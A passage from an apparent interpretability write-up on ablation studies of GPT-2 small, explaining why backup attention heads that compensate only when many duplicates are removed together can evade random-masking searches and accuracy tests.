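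This resembles the example with three duplicates, but the effect may not require more than two heads, because L11H2 might interact with just one of the other two mover heads. Removing L11H2 together with each of them in turn would show how much of the +0.596 comes from pairs.

### Backups that appear only after many removals

The bet fails if an important effect appears only when many particular components are off at the same time. The example with duplicates shows how quickly such an effect becomes hard to find as their number grows:

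| Number of duplicates | Random runs with all of them off | Coefficients involved | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 7 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 0.00001 |

With 20 duplicates, there are many coefficients, and some involve large sets. Inclusion and exclusion, counted from the intact network, would describe the same backup with a single 20-way term of 10. But calculating that term requires the run with all 20 heads off, and 27,500 random runs have less than a 3% chance of including that run.

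The usual accuracy test would not reveal the failure either. The chance that at least one of 10,000 random masks removes all 20 duplicates is about 1%, so a model that omits the backup could still score almost perfectly. A high score therefore shows that such backups rarely matter under random removal. But circuit researchers choose which heads to remove. When they disable everything outside a circuit, they may switch off all 20 duplicates at once, and the prediction would be wrong by 10.

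Removing more heads in each run helps expose deep backups in the simplest case, but it also disables the components those backups work with. If each head has a 90% chance of being off, all 20 duplicates are off in about 12% of runs. If the duplicates also depend on D, E and F being on, only about one run in 8,000 has all 20 duplicates off and those three heads on.

In GPT-2 small, the known backups compensate only partly for a removed head, so a search that starts by removing single heads can still detect an effect. But a search that relies on removing known groups can't find a backup for components that nobody has thought to remove together.
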